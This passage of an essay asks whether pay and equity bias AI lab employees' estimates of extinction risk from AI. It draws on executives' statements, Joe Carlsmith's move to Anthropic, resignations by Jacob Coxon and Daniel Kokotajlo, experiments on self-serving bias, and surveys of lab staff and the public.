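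If frightening people helped sell AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should have been doing it. Lovely found that, as of December 2024, Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical".

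Lovely also found that the lab leaders who did talk about extinction had toned it down as their companies grew. In September 2024, Altman published an essay on the coming age of AI that didn't mention extinction. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation had made the leaders more careful, though he grants they may have changed their minds.

His survey is good evidence that most of the industry did not see doom as a selling point, but weaker evidence about the labs, because a start-up that needs billions from investors may gain from sounding dangerous where Apple would not. The trend he described has also reversed, at least for Altman and Amodei. But their new warnings would be an odd way to advertise, since Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell in the days that followed, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

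Safety advocates also reply that the fear is older than the companies. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the concerns are a corporate PR stunt is "demonstrably false", since they go back decades and he had worked in the field long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (transcript at openparliament.ca). He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. In October 2026, Alexander said that many of the executives themselves gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that some did so before there was an industry to promote.

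This shows that nobody invented the fear to sell chatbots. Today's warnings could still be partly marketing, because a company can use its leaders' sincere beliefs to sell its products. Barnett makes the same kind of argument when he says that his doubts came before his company, so safety advocates who accept it in Amodei's defense should accept it in Barnett's.

### Optimists without shares

Some people who doubt that AI will kill everyone have no lab pay to protect. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects that the news media treat people who build AI as the natural experts on whether it will end the world. She is a harsh critic of the industry and an optimist only in that she doesn't expect extinction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a 2023 public debate that AI was not an existential threat.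 Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, as electricity did.

Safety advocates can say that optimists outside the labs have normalcy bias, or that they have reputations to protect after years of calling AI overhyped. Either could be true. But if safety advocates attribute every lab employee's optimism to pay and everyone else's to something else, no optimist could count as evidence against their theory. Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of AI. Optimists like Mitchell show that an informed person can reach a low estimate of AI risk without being paid to, although a salary may still have influenced someone at a lab who reached the same estimate.

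Lab staff also argue that money would be no use to them if AI killed them. They say nobody would knowingly trade their own life and their children's lives for shares, so people who work at a lab must really think the work is worth the risk.

This defence doesn't account for the self-interested OpenAI engineer whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagined. Suppose she values her own life at $10 million, and her work adds one in a million to the chance that AI kills everyone. The expected cost to her is $10, far less than an hour's pay, but the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 8,000. A purely selfish person would take the job, and the money would be useful to her in the likely event that everyone survived. The defence also assumes that people recognise the trade they are making, whereas motivated reasoning would keep them from seeing it.

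### Why staff stay

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He left in November 2025 to help write the principles that Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to follow. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks that Anthropic could be the company that causes this and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to try to build it.

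He took the job anyway because he thinks labs can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models, setting standards for the industry and giving credible evidence of danger. It seems to him that the world would be worse without Anthropic. Even if he is wrong about that, he believes a particular person's work there can do more good than harm. The only kind of justification he accepts for building superintelligence now is that someone else would build it otherwise. He adds that people can abuse this excuse when they just "want to be part of the action".

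Carlsmith also names most of the biases that a critic would. He expects his colleagues' views to influence his own, and he admits that a salary and equity could distort his judgement. He plans to keep in touch with people who disagree with him and to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would severely damage its business.

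One reader thought Carlsmith's post was a full justification for not working at Anthropic and accused him of twisting his reasoning to take the job. Another replied that he had weighed the same considerations differently. Carlsmith probably could not have satisfied the first reader, because he seemed to be ignoring the objections he included and would have seemed unaware of them if he had left them out.

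A sharper criticism concerned his shares. In the comments on another copy of the post, *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, a reader asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe should stand to lose a fortune by saying so. An Anthropic employee answered that they hardly ever thought about their shares when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. Someone else pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed and said that their friends at work and their secure, high-status job probably biased them much more than the shares did.

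Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest and said he would accept the equity for now. He wanted money to give away, but also for security, his family and funding his own projects. This admission makes the rest of his account easier to believe. But planning to donate doesn't remove the conflict, because a donor wants the share price to rise as much as someone who will keep the money.

His fear of AI probably didn't come from Anthropic's money or marketing, because he had published it years earlier. His belief that he can do more good inside the company is easier to suspect of bias, because he formed it when he got the job offer.

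Other staff have since warned the public without leaving. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key people at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. These staff clearly weren't hiding the danger to protect the share price.

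Joe Benton also agreed with Coxon about the danger, but had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that tests the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading lab to spend too little on safety because the penalty for falling behind is too great. If he is right, the labs would take too many risks even if all their staff judged the danger correctly.

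## Evidence on whether pay and position shift judgements of AI risk

### What a stake does to belief

Lab staff differ from other people in many ways besides their shares, so comparing the two groups can't show how the shares affect beliefs. Some experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a side and then measuring what they believe. The best-known of these experiments don't involve AI labs, but they come close to isolating the effect Sinclair described.

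In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues paired students as plaintiff and defendant, gave both the same file from a Texas lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and had them negotiate a settlement of the $100,000 claim. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, with a bonus for a close prediction. When students knew their side before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle.

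The students had no reason to exaggerate in a private prediction that could earn them money, so they probably believed what they wrote. Most of the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that it comes from evaluating information selectively. If so, an engineer who first reads the case for catastrophe after joining a lab is in a worse position to judge it than Joe Carlsmith, who studied it for years before he had any Anthropic shares.

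Carlsmith also listed his own possible biases, though this may help less than one would hope. When researchers warned students about self-serving bias before a negotiation, the two sides' predictions stayed about as far apart as they were without the warning, apparently because each student expected the bias to affect the other person. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case did narrow the gap.

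A student who plays a plaintiff for an hour in an experiment is in a very different position from someone who has spent five years at OpenAI. Lab staff have far more money at stake, which could make the bias stronger. But the bias could also be reduced by their knowledge of the subject and the chance to argue about it with informed critics.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether skill and argument remove the effect. At four international debating competitions, 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys on 19 motions. Organisers assigned each debater a side at random and allowed 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked debaters how likely a factual statement relevant to the motion was to be true. For a motion on free movement in the European Union, the statement was that more than 35 percent of UK citizens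 polled in 2018 thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, did the UK more harm than good.

Debaters tended to believe facts that helped their assigned side. They also became more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win, so they weren't just trusting their own skill. These effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical debater from the middle of the group to roughly the 60th percentile. Their assigned side made little difference to how they divided money between charities connected with the motion.

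Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't noticeably shrink the gap. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but no less biased about the strength of their side's case. But the effect was only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies, so anyone who relies on those studies alone will probably overestimate the bias.

Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 for some debaters, and found no statistically significant change. Even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to avoid small errors, because the scoring rule punished them very lightly. If the evidence justified a 50 percent estimate, a debater who said 60 percent reduced the chance of winning by one percentage point, which cost 50 cents on average with the larger prize. A lab researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe ten points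 too low usually faces no penalty, at least until something goes wrong.

Part of the bias came from debaters spending more effort on arguments for their own side. Among lab staff, the people who write policy papers and speak to the press do the work most like debating. Most engineers are less like debaters because they don't have to argue the company's case all day. Professional safety advocates resemble debaters fairly closely, since they may argue one side for decades.

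Neither experiment involved people with careers and fortunes at stake. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied people who did have them at stake, mid-level managers in the business of turning home loans into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They looked up what about 400 of these managers did with their own homes. A manager who expected prices to collapse should have sold, or at least put off buying a bigger house. Between 2004 and 2006 the managers, on average, neither timed the market nor showed caution, and certain groups of them bought particularly aggressively. This counts against the popular view that such people had seen the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses. In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers, who knew the property market but worked outside the securities business, did better with their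 own homes.

So the managers apparently believed in what they were selling. That fits motivated reasoning much better than deceit, but it doesn't show that bonuses produced the belief. People who trusted the housing market may have been more likely to go into mortgage securities.

There is no good equivalent of this test for AI, because selling shares wouldn't protect someone from human extinction the way selling a house protects them from a fall in house prices. The managers also resemble AI optimists more than they resemble Amodei's staff, many of whom say openly that a catastrophe may be coming.

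### Are lab staff less worried than other people?

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

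These answers count against one version of the normalcy bias charge, because the staff don't expect life to go on as usual. But the answers don't measure how afraid the staff are. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), the survey's five subjects were capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and re-employment, which leaves out catastrophe. A person can expect very fast progress and still think it will end well.

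The two groups were also surveyed differently. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own employees and did not weight the 1,334 answers, which came from all departments. The employees were answering three months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and may have wanted to sound confident about its product. They had also used the product more than almost anyone else.

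*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53 percent called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Taken literally, that could make the typical American more pessimistic than Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who estimates the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. But people who choose "somewhat likely" may have no number in mind and may be thinking of a much longer period. When Anthropic asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears at the end of 2025, the most common was that AI would take people's jobs.

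Academics make a better comparison, since they understand the technology and most hold no lab shares. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, between 38 and 51 percent of the mostly academic researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Only one wording produced the majority that Alexander reports. Hubinger and Carlsmith also put the risk at 10 percent or more, but they chose to publish their estimates, and colleagues who didn't may think differently.

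Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes wide gaps between the views of AI experts and the public on employment, the economy and healthcare. These gaps can't isolate the effect of pay, because experts also know more about AI. To isolate it, a pollster would need to ask a random sample of lab staff and a group of comparable academics the same question about catastrophe. Asking new employees on their first day and again when their first shares vest would help even more. Because the same people would answer both times, differences in who joins couldn't explain a change in their answers, although what they had learned at work still could.

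International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported in October that researchers were publicly criticising their employers' decisions and pushing for stronger safety measures and government oversight. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also joined public campaigns to influence policy. Competition for talent had pushed the pay of some of the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers have a lot to lose if AI development stops, but they can also risk annoying an employer who would struggle to replace them. A junior engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares has less money at stake and possibly more reason to keep quiet.

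*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The report came out in November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when staff still held many shares they couldn't sell. Any Anthropic employees among the sources were risking their own wealth by talking.

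Two dozen people is still a small number compared with the 1,334 who answered Anthropic's staff poll, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. But the report is good evidence that some lab employees who own shares aren't convinced that their labs' models are safe.

Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These employees were paid in the same kind of shares as the bosses they accused of incentive bias, so owning shares alone does not settle what someone believes. Perhaps position matters more than pay, since executives have to answer to investors and researchers see the test results first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements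 that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

### What a costly resignation shows

An employee who gives up money to leave provides stronger evidence of sincerity than one who talks to a reporter anonymously. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He gave up all of it, though staying those two months would have earned him only about an eighth if his shares vested evenly over the usual four years. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

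Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its main competitor was acting responsibly, which counts against the suspicion that he wanted to damage the competitor. A public scare that led to a pause would hurt OpenAI's value too, so his equity gave him another reason to stay silent.

Coxon's account of Anthropic was milder than the headlines suggested. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what pressure to race would do later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. This supports the charge that people at Anthropic find excuses for taking part, though it is the impression of one person who had been there four months.

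When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and staff who refused stood to lose equity that had already vested. He refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo did not know that when he refused to sign.

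Both men evidently meant what they said, but people can make real sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false. In 2011 the economist Ned Augenblick and three colleagues approached followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who had announced that the Rapture would come on May 21. They offered each follower either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted date. Almost all took the $5 because they sincerely expected to have no use for money by then.

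Coxon and Kokotajlo had much better grounds for concern than Camping's followers, since they had worked with the technology and many experts share their fears. Those grounds make their warnings about the size of the risk credible, whereas the money they were prepared to lose mainly shows that they believed what they were saying.

People who resign don't represent lab staff any better than those who stay. Suppose ten researchers look at the same evidence and honestly put the risk of catastrophe at 5, 10, 15 percent and so on up to 50, and everyone above 35 percent resigns. The three who leave average 45 percent and the seven who stay average 20, while the average for all ten is 27.5. A journalist who interviews the first group and a pollster who surveys the second will get very different answers, although nobody has changed their mind.

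Now suppose the lab pays so well that only the researcher at 50 percent resigns. The average among the remaining staff rises from 20 percent to 25 percent, because two worried people have stayed for the money. Generous equity can therefore make a lab's workforce more worried on average, even while it strongly affects what people do. A lot of fear among well-paid staff is good evidence that their pay hasn't stopped them from seeing the danger, but it doesn't show that pay has no influence on their decision to keep building.

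Decisions to leave a lab depend on money and other factors as well as p(doom). Carlsmith and Joe Benton both take the danger seriously, but Carlsmith joined Anthropic while Benton left to work on holding the labs to account from outside. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Someone with the same job and the same fears but no savings may still be there. Other worried people never apply to a lab, so they don't appear among the staff or the resignations.

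Leaving creates new incentives. Coxon's resignation post has had more than 115 million views, and it would be embarrassing for him to announce next year that he had overreacted. Kokotajlo later founded a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, which would probably get much less attention if he decided there was little to worry about.
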